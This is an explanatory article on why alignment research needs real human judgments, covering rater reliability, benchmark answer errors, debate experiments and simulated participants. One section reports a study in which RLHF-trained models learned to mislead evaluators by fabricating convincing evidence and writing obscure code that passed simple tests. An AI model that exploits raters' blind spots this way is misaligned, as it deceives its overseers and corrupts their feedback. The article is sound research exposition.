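# Human data that AI systems cannot generate for alignment research

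## What is human-grounded data, and why might AI be unable to generate it?

AI alignment is the task of getting artificial intelligence systems to reliably do what people want. What people want is too complicated to write down as a set of rules, so developers mostly teach it through examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more outputs from a model and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. With AI feedback, a model does the picking instead of a person. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model chooses between answers based on a list of principles written by people.

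Human-grounded data are data whose content depends on what actual people prefer, judge or do, rather than on what a model outputs. Alignment researchers use them for training and for many other purposes. A model can produce ratings faster and more cheaply than any person, and it can replace some human-grounded data without loss, but it can at best predict others. Telling the two kinds apart takes care, because the same click on the same screen may belong to either.

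### Four kinds of data

Preference studies record which of several outputs people favour. In AttuneBench, a 2026 benchmark of emotional intelligence in conversation, participants chose between replies from models, and the benchmark includes their choices.

Expert annotations are labels from people who know enough about a subject to judge it. *Data collection for AI alignment*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists several such jobs, including evaluating whether a critique of an argument is good. Researchers also use annotations as reference labels to check LLM judges, which are large language models that grade or compare outputs.

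In a human-subject test of oversight, researchers have people act as supervisors and measure how well they do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets, some about whether a plan for an AI agent was dangerous or whether a model was lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters, only some of whom had AI help.

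Measurements of judgment reliability show whether two raters give the same answer, and whether one rater gives the same answer when the wording changes. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) cites the finding that people's ratings of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally". These measurements also matter for the other kinds of data. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on improving LLM judges, advises interpreting a judge's agreement with people relative to how well those people agree with one another.

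### Subject, instrument, standard of comparison

A person can contribute to a dataset in three quite different capacities, and whether a model could take over depends on the capacity.

Sometimes researchers are studying the participants themselves, so the response is the fact they want to record. If most participants prefer the shorter of two replies, they cannot be wrong about that preference, careless clicking aside. The same holds when the question is whether a debate misleads people. If a model predicts that judges will see through a false argument and the judges fall for it, the prediction was wrong. A participant's wrong answer can even be the most valuable thing in the record. Shi and colleagues found that raters with AI help corrected the AI's errors less often. Those missed errors are the result that matters in a study of oversight, although they would be useless to someone who only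 wanted correct labels.

Some human labels record facts that don't depend on who is judging, such as whether a proof is correct. Human referees are an expensive and rather unreliable way to find errors in proofs, and a proof-checking program does the job better. In such cases there is no reason to prefer human labels for their own sake. Someone still has to establish that the automated method is better, which takes an independent check, such as running code it has judged or comparing a sample of its labels with those of careful experts.

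Sometimes researchers' performance on a task serves as a baseline for interpreting a model's score on the same task. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's model Sonnet answered 65.3% of the questions correctly, while committees of three unassisted raters managed 62.5%. Sonnet's score would be hard to interpret without the human one. If a model had simulated the raters, the study would have compared one model with another.

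A model can write "I prefer the first reply" as easily as a person can. But when data is meant to describe people or use their judgment as the standard, the model's sentence is a prediction about people, and only their responses can show whether it is a good one. More capable models may predict better, but their output is still a prediction. In this sense, AI might be unable to generate human-grounded data. How much this matters in practice is an empirical question, since there would be little reason to pay for people's actual responses if the prediction error were negligible.

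Chen and Xie observe in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026) that much alignment research assumes the right benchmark for a machine is how humans would act in its situation. Yet researchers have found, by asking people, that they do not always judge humans and AI systems identically. A model with an excellent grasp of how people judge one another could easily miss this difference when predicting their judgments of AI.

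Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) draw a similar distinction for annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive annotation surveys what individual annotators believe, while prescriptive annotation has them apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Prescriptive annotators are used as instruments rather than studied as subjects, so a model that followed the guidelines more consistently would be a better instrument. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why annotators' judgments should count. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about some moral or social fact, or have authority, as representatives of the wider population, to determine what a system does. Authority is a stronger reason for asking people than accuracy, because a model that predicted their answers perfectly would still lack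 their authority. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to the model that suits it. This seems right, because a single rating of "better" often mixes a question of fact with a question of taste.

A dataset can also change roles. Shi and colleagues took 800 pairs of replies from AttuneBench, kept the original participants' choices, and showed the same pairs to new raters and to models. In AttuneBench, the participants' choices were the object of study, but Shi and colleagues used them as an answer key, counting a rater or model as right if it matched them. The new presentation left out earlier parts of the conversation that the participants had seen, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect agreement with the labels. The data are still as good a record of what the participants preferred, but they are weaker as a key for marking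 people who have read less of the conversation.

### Irving and Askell's argument for experiments on people

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that alignment methods depend on facts about human judgment that nobody had tested. They start from the scheme described above, which asks people many questions about what is better or worse, trains a model on the answers, and optimises an AI system against that model. If people answered every question reliably and accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would be in the machine learning. But people have biases and sometimes lack the knowledge a question requires. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law. Some problems, such as designing the best transit system, need more thought than a person can give them.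 In other cases, the correct answer depends on a community's norms, which researchers will miss if they ask the wrong question.

Irving and Askell therefore suggest aiming for the answer people would give without these limitations, if they had unlimited time and all the relevant knowledge. No one can observe that answer directly, but several proposals for scalable oversight try to approximate it. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) prefer "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*.) The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda describes the general idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which human judgment is dependable.

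Irving and Askell examine a proposal called debate in detail. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who declares one of them the winner. Each may say anything, including that the other has left something out. For example, when asked where the judge should go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer. The judge need not have known anything about passports. The hope is that the most convincing arguments will support true and useful answers, because an honest debater can expose a false claim that the judge would not have spotted alone. To see what the opponent adds, experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. In open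 consultancy, the adviser picks the answer.

Whether debate works depends on the judge. Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier. A judge who will correct a bias once somebody points it out becomes less biased, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed gives the debaters an incentive to confirm it. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability. They call this threshold only an intuition and say that, even if it exists, they don't know which side of it people fall on, a question that theory about the game cannot settle.

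In 2019 AI systems could not debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed debate experiments with people as both the debaters and the judge. Each experiment would test whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Good tasks are hard to find because the experimenter must know the true answer while the judge does not, the false answer must be plausible, the judge must be able to check a few facts, and the full argument must be too long for one debater to write out. For example, a choice between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with 40% probability and $3 otherwise may be too simple to test biased reasoning. The gamble is worth $2.20 on average (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3), and if that short calculation settles the question, a dishonest debater has little chance of persuading the judge otherwise.

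Irving and Askell tried two versions of debate informally. In one, the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The debaters could draw rectangles and make claims about what was inside them, and each could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle the dispute. Irving and Askell distrusted this result because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which a human liar would struggle to do but a trained AI might not. In the other version, experts debated theoretical computer science before a layperson. The first judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. The next judge could ask questions throughout, and that judge and the others who later read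 the transcript all identified the honest debater. These were a handful of games among colleagues, and Irving and Askell offer the transcripts as illustrations, not as data.

Their chief worry was that an experiment would approve a scheme that does not work. People may be poor liars from lack of practice or from distaste, so honesty could win against human debaters but lose against machines. The human debaters were stand-ins, and a capable model can replace them, probably with some gain in realism. But the experiment was studying the judge, so using a model as the judge would change what the experiment is about. AISI still suggests using human participants in place of models where a new protocol is beyond what current models can carry out. Unlike the reason for having a human judge, this reason weakens as models improve.

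### "AI alignment is a human problem"

Irving later joined AISI, where he and his colleagues restated the argument in *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026). They point out that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training. People curate the data, express the preferences, audit the finished systems and oversee them in use. Yet they think the cognitive and social properties of those judgements remain strikingly under-examined. Irving and Askell had made much the same complaint seven years earlier.

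In 2019, people had to stand in for AI systems because the systems were too weak. Now AI systems solve expert-level problems, fail in unexpected ways, and produce more behaviour than people can watch. Voudouris and colleagues therefore describe the central challenge as amplifying human supervision so that it stays reliable, and they name five bottlenecks.

Biased and context-sensitive judgement is the most familiar of these difficulties. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions context effects, in which an irrelevant alternative shifts the choice between two options, and anchoring, which skews numerical estimates. Plural and contested values are a different kind of difficulty, because people may disagree without anyone being mistaken. Limited attention and throughput affect, for instance, an auditor who must catch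 a rare failure among actions that are nearly all harmless. Limited counterfactual reasoning makes it hard to judge what would have happened had a system acted otherwise. Verification is limited by expertise when a rater reads a program and cannot tell whether it will run.

AI help looks most promising for throughput and expertise, where people serve mainly as measuring instruments and better instruments are welcome. It can do much less about contested values. A model may describe a disagreement well, but it has no standing to settle it for the people who disagree. Bias is a mixed case because biased raters are unreliable for finding out which answer is true but useful for studying how the bias works, which someone has to understand before anyone can correct for it. Even for throughput and expertise, researchers still need to study whether people with an AI assistant catch more errors or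 merely agree with the assistant more often.

### Cheap feedback and automated researchers

Cost pushes developers to leave people out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes an economic shift towards AI feedback and self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs), and warns that this weakens the idea that human feedback can keep correcting models. The paper also criticises human ratings, because users prefer fluent, agreeable outputs that inspire confidence, even when these make them less sceptical than they should be. A model that learned to imitate such ratings would reproduce the fault at lower cost. LLM judges have other faults. As *PromptOps* reports from earlier studies, they can favour an answer because of its position, length or origin in their own model family, and choosing a more capable judge does not by itself fix this.

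The other pressure comes from automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and report alignment experiments. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI starts to improve itself, and some parts of alignment research are already automated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes automating alignment research as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, but argues that it could go badly wrong even if no agent attempts sabotage. Alignment research contains many hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they measure proxies, such as a model's score on an honesty test, and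 then judge what the score implies. A mistake in that judgment can affect a whole body of work without anyone noticing.

Training the agents on human approval would not solve the problem, because approval does not indicate correctness on these tasks, as Bowkis and colleagues note. Collecting more approvals of the same kind would not help either if the raters all share the mistake. It would help to know when people approve of wrong answers, and experimenters can find this out by giving people problems whose answers the experimenters already know. An automated researcher could design such an experiment, recruit the participants and analyse the results, but people would have to make the judgements.

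## How reliable are human raters and experts, and how is that measured?

Before researchers use human judgments to check an AI system, they need to know how far to trust those judgments. Measurement theory, which comes from the social sciences, distinguishes two kinds of error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) associates random errors, which vary each time someone repeats the measurement, with poor reliability, and systematic errors, or bias, with poor validity. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Reliability is easier to check because it takes only a second set of ratings. To check validity, researchers need correct answers established in some other way.

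### Agreement, kappa and retests

The simplest measure of reliability is agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of chatbot replies and pick the same reply in 73 of them. This is less impressive than it sounds, since two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

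κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If both raters pick each side half the time, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ = (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and their kappa will be zero. A raw agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the frequency of each label.

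In a retest, the same rater judges the same item again, ideally after forgetting the first answer. If raters agree with themselves 73% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, individual inconsistency alone can explain their disagreements. If they agree with themselves 95% of the time but with each other only 73% of the time, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. These may be differences in taste, knowledge or how people read the instructions, which a retest cannot distinguish.

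Experts can disagree with their own earlier judgments surprisingly often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. On biopsies with atypia, a borderline category, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Another study found 48% concordance among pathologists on such cases, compared with 75.3% for breast biopsies overall. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from individual pathologists being inconsistent. In field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, the kappa for major depression was only 0.28, even though clinicians had structured criteria.

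### The agreement ceiling

Agreement between raters also limits how well a model can appear to do. Suppose that on every comparison each rater independently picks the majority's favourite, meaning the reply that most people would prefer, with probability p. Two raters agree if both side with the majority or both go against it, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which gives p = (1 + √0.46) / 2 ≈ 0.84. A perfect predictor would name the majority's favourite every time, and it would match a single rater's label 84% of the time. This is the agreement ceiling. A developer who saw a score of 84% and tried to fix the remaining 16% would be chasing noise.

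The same arithmetic helps interpret the common claim that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Here that would mean a match of 73%, the same as a single human rater achieves. A model at that level would still fall well short of the majority view.

Asking more people gives a better standard. If one rater picks the population's favourite with probability p, the majority of three raters picks it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.93. With five raters, the probability is about 0.97.

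These numbers assume that every comparison is equally hard. If everyone instead agreed on 46 of the 100 comparisons and was evenly split on the other 54, two raters would again agree on 73 (all 46 plus half of the 54). But the ceiling would now be 73%, because any prediction about the 54 would be right only half the time, and polling more raters on them wouldn't help because there is no majority to find. When raters agree 73% of the time and use the labels equally often, the true ceiling is between 73% and 84%. Narrowing that range requires several ratings of each item, and many datasets have only one or two.

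### When raters share a mistake

So far p has measured how often a rater sides with the majority. We can't also read it as how often a rater is right, because the equation has a second solution, p = 0.16. In a task with two options, raters who each get 84% of the answers wrong agree with each other exactly as often as raters who each get 84% right. We can discard the lower solution when p refers to the majority view, because most people side with the majority by definition, but the agreement data can't rule it out when p refers to the truth.

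In a less extreme and more realistic case, suppose the majority is wrong on 20 of the 100 comparisons because most people fall for the same trick. A single rater will then be right about 70% of the time, a majority of three about 76%, and a majority of a thousand 80%. Agreement between two raters is still 73% and kappa is still 0.46. Averaging removes the random errors but leaves the shared ones, which no statistic computed from the ratings alone could reveal.

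Comparing people's judgments with a model's may not reveal errors they share. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* that people and LLM judges may agree simply because similar biases affect both. They conclude that researchers may have to validate the human annotators too in some tasks.

### How much raters agree in practice

Borgohain and Mariathas report that people agreed with each other a little over 80% of the time in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot replies. If the raters chose each side equally often, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 and a ceiling of at most 89%.

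Agreement between raters varies widely across other tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues assembled 20 datasets of human judgments about language and, where items had several ratings, measured how well one rater matched the pooled answer of all the raters. Kappa was 1.0 for identifying the strategy behind a piece of reasoning, 0.74 for a dataset on the accuracy of summaries, and only 0.27 and 0.32 for two sets of labels on the safety of chatbot conversations. A model that had learned everything it could about both safety and summaries would still agree with people much less on safety.

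Some of this variation comes from how researchers set the task. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation in language generation, which found vague instructions and criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all. Annotators then have to guess what "fluency" means, and their ratings can differ because they guessed differently, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the text.

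The most detailed recent analysis concerns HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, for which physicians decided whether a chatbot's reply met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had only two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders who did that at random would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4.

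Differences in strictness between physicians explained little of their disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels, while the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The medical specialty of the question also made little difference.

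Graders disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine was unsettled. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, 13.4% where the medicine was unsettled, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. A plausible reason is that physicians can agree that a good reply should admit the evidence is unclear, but they fill in missing details about a patient differently. This suggests that better-written cases would reduce disagreement, though perhaps not by much, since the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

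Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict from the text which cases would divide the physicians. A model using features such as length did slightly better than chance, and one using embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) did no better than chance. A stronger model might succeed, but with these methods, finding out where physicians disagree still required asking them.

### Noise or a real difference of view?

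Whether disagreement is a defect depends on what the labels are for. If two physicians differ because one misread the reply, researchers should remove the error. If they differ because one accepts more risk on a patient's behalf, a single "correct" label would hide a real difference in medical judgment. HealthBench lists both kinds of cause, including ambiguous criteria, risk tolerance and preferred communication style. Its data cannot properly separate them because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on the pathologists' retests, that individual inconsistency might account for 20–40% of the unexplained variation. They recommend retesting physicians before looking for subtler causes.

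In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize alignment datasets for filtering out examples with low agreement as noise. These include cases in which people's values conflict, so a model trained on the remaining examples learns to imitate a consensus that does not exist. The criticism is fair for questions of value, on which whole populations can differ, but filtering is reasonable when low agreement comes from careless rating. Keeping every individual label, as Borgohain and Mariathas recommend, lets researchers decide later which examples to filter out and distinguish a model's wrong answers from those that match a minority of raters.

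### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts also disagree about questions that are supposed to have one definite answer. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 difficult academic questions that nearly 1,000 specialists wrote to test AI systems. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026), contributors competed for a prize pool of $500,000 and could submit a question only if leading models failed it. Reviewers with graduate degrees checked the submissions, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full. The reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

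The rule that models must fail a question can make wrong official answers much more common in the benchmark than in the experts' submissions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, and the question gets through. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. If 3% of the attempts had wrong official answers and all of these passed, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16%.

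FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) were wrong or misleading according to published research. HLE's organisers reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves and put the figure at about 18%. It rose to 25% if they counted a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented. Some dissenters had missed a decades-old paper or did not know a concept that another reviewer recognised. Others had looked for the best possible answer when the question asked for the best of the options offered. Some of the apparent errors in the answers were therefore reviewers' mistakes, and it took discussion among several experts to identify them.

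Phan and colleagues estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. They had students from top American universities work through a sample of 200 questions, revised the dataset, and repeated the exercise with another 200. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the official answer is wrong in every disputed case, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. This hardly mattered when the best models scored under 10%, but it matters more as scores approach that level.

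Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has been corrected several times. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* reports that in April 2025 the organisers removed errors that the public had correctly reported, replaced some of the questions from a reserve pool and fixed the total at 2,500. They have also announced a continually updated version. FutureHouse released a smaller vetted set. More recently, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists HLE-Diamond, a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions.

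*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) is the most thorough published audit of Humanity's Last Exam. The team had outside experts review each question, ran several models on it eight times, and left the final decision to their own experts. Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged, 1,143 were repaired, and 689 were left as uncertain. Some repairs affected only the worked solution, which isn't scored, and the team did not attempt repairs in fields where correctness is hard to settle, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

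One of the faulty questions concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the target accepts the proposals if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that graphics chips introduce small numerical differences, but the correct theoretical answer is exactly 100%. The question's author evidently knew the hardware well, and a reviewer could easily have missed the mistake.

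When Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of some questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on those questions rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its score on the whole text-only set rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the experts could see the models' answers while correcting the key and may have been drawn towards them. Still, a 38-point increase is hard to explain unless many of the original answers were wrong. The models helped find suspicious questions, but someone had to decide in each case whether the model or the expert was wrong.

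### What people wrongly approve

The errors in HLE are scattered across many subjects and authors. For alignment, errors that most raters make in the same direction are more worrying, because a model can learn to exploit them. Earlier studies found that people tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. This is understandable because, as AISI notes, non-experts can judge whether to trust an expert from surface features such as tone and confidence. That works as long as confident people tend to know what they are talking about, but training on human approval can break the connection by rewarding a model for sounding confident whether or not it is right.

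Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training would make models misleading. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for instance by instructing them to deceive, but Wen and colleagues gave no such instruction. They trained two small models with RLHF, one for answering questions and one for programming, and compared people's judgments of each model's output before and after training.

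For question answering, Wen and colleagues used passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five readers recruited on the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers because several people had worked on the reading questions without a time limit, and each programming problem came with a set of tests, 34 on average.

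The question-answering model was trained in two ways, one using a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between replies. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the student evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

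| Training reward | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance at judging whether outputs were correct. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the approval of wrong outputs only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

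Lower effort does not explain the rise in evaluators' errors. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. A few gullible people cannot explain it either, because the error rate rose for at least 71% of the evaluators in each setup. The statistical evidence for programming is weak, though (p = 0.049, with only ten students). When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which shows that the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

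The trained question-answering model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests and the untrained model's program failed them, even though the trained model's program passed fewer of the benchmark's tests (26.8% against 58.3%).

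The programming data also show that evaluators shared mistakes. Their verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with correctness. If correctness had been the only thing their verdicts had in common, two evaluators' verdicts would have correlated at about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. They were evidently responding to something else they all noticed, such as whether a program passed simple tests.

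The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's systems or about experts with hours to spend. But the mechanism does not depend on model size, and much everyday feedback comes from people who are equally rushed.

Wen and colleagues could measure the gap between approval and correctness only by showing people the new outputs and comparing their verdicts with known answers. From approval ratings alone, they would have concluded that the models had improved. Scores on the known answers would have shown no improvement, but not that people were being fooled. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing, although a similar detector had been almost perfect at catching a model that other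 researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The same evaluators' error rates from before the models were trained would also have been misleading, because training changed the errors.

### Are unreliable labels worth collecting?

Replacing human raters with models doesn't avoid the problem of unreliable labels. Models are often more consistent than people, but researchers usually validate LLM judges against human labels, so any doubts about the labels carry over to the judges. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a calculation that supports ending the collection of human labels: if reference labels are only 70% reproducible, an AI system's measured agreement with them can be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

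A better reply is that researchers can correct for an error once they have measured it. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are correct, the raters will approve 65% of them (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40). Someone who knows the raters' two approval rates can work backwards from the 65%:

share correct = (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.5

Suppose that training raises the approval of wrong answers from 40% to 65%, much as in the question-answering experiment, but leaves the answers no better. Overall approval rises to 77.5%. With the old rates, the formula would give (0.775 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.75, and the developer would wrongly conclude that accuracy had risen from 50% to 75%. With the new rates, it gives the correct figure, (0.775 − 0.65) / (0.90 − 0.65) = 0.5. The correction works only if someone keeps measuring how often raters approve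 right and wrong answers from the current model.

Researchers can also try to prevent errors by changing how they collect ratings. AISI suggests pooling several raters, letting them discuss a case before rating it, giving them more time, or giving more weight to those who are confident. Pooling reduces random errors but not errors the raters share. Discussion could help if one rater has spotted what is misleading about a case and can explain it to the others. Weighting by confidence could easily backfire, since Wen and colleagues' readers approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained. Researchers should use questions with known answers to test whether any of these methods works for a given task.

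This reply weakens as the two approval rates get closer, because the formula divides by the difference between them, so small errors in measuring the rates produce large errors in the result. If raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, their approval contains no information about correctness and the objection holds. Researchers also have to assume that people make the same mistakes on questions with known answers as on the open-ended questions that matter most in alignment, which have no answer key.

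## Can a model stand in for the people being studied?

Recruiting people takes weeks and costs money, and a team with a new oversight method may have dozens of versions to test. Simulated participants, which are models prompted or trained to respond as a person would in a survey or experiment, are fast and cheap. Social scientists have compared them with real respondents often enough to show where they do well and where they fail.

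### How researchers make simulated participants

The simplest method is to describe a person in the prompt, such as a 52-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, and ask the model how she would answer a survey question. Many such profiles, chosen to match the population, make up a synthetic or "silicon" sample. A more ambitious method gives the model a long record of one real person, such as an interview or the answers to hundreds of questions. People often call the result a digital twin. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on choices that people made in past studies.

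For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans and had an AI interview each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. The AI followed a script that sociologists had written for another project. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments.

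To simulate one participant's answer, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into the prompt, told the model to imitate the person, and asked the survey question. They compared the reply with the participant's own answer. Two weeks later the participants answered everything again, which showed how often people give the same answer twice.

The transcripts contained explicit answers to roughly one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

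### What "85% as accurate" means

In the main 2024 result, the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. The simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, and the participants matched 81.25% of their own answers two weeks later, a ratio of 0.85.

Dividing by the retest makes sense, because no one should expect a model to be more consistent than the person it imitates. But the resulting scale is easy to misread at both ends. The score can exceed 1, for the same reason that the agreement ceiling is higher than the agreement between two raters. If every question had two options and was equally hard, a perfect predictor of someone's settled opinions would match about 90% of their answers.

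The bottom of the scale matters more. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and included simpler ways of guessing:

| How the survey answer is predicted | Matches participant's answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
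| Smaller model fine-tuned on participants' data | 75.2% |
| Participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Guessing the most common answer for everyone would score 59.3 / 79.5, or about 0.75, on the retest scale. Demographic traits add barely a point of raw accuracy. The interview closes half the gap between the common-answer score and the retest, and the interview and survey answers together close two-thirds. This is a substantial gain, but smaller than a reader might infer from the 85% figure.

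Two years of progress in language models had little effect on the interview result, which went from 68.85% to 69.4%. The comparison is rough because the revision dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. The improvement came mostly from giving the model more information that people had supplied about themselves. Even this didn't help on the economic games, where none of the prompted simulations predicted a participant's choices better than the sample's average choice did.

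Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, although they designed the study and collected the data beforehand. The researchers conclude that their findings do not establish that simulated observations can replace human ones.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Many researchers care less about individuals than about the effect of a treatment, such as how far a message shifts opinion on average. For their 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 a fictitious respondent's profile, the text that people in one condition had read, and the question that followed. The predicted effect was the difference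 between the average simulated answers in two conditions. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters' results.

The work has held up fairly well. The final version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public before GPT-4's training cutoff, so the model cannot simply have been reproducing published results. This is the best evidence that a simulator can predict results it has not seen.

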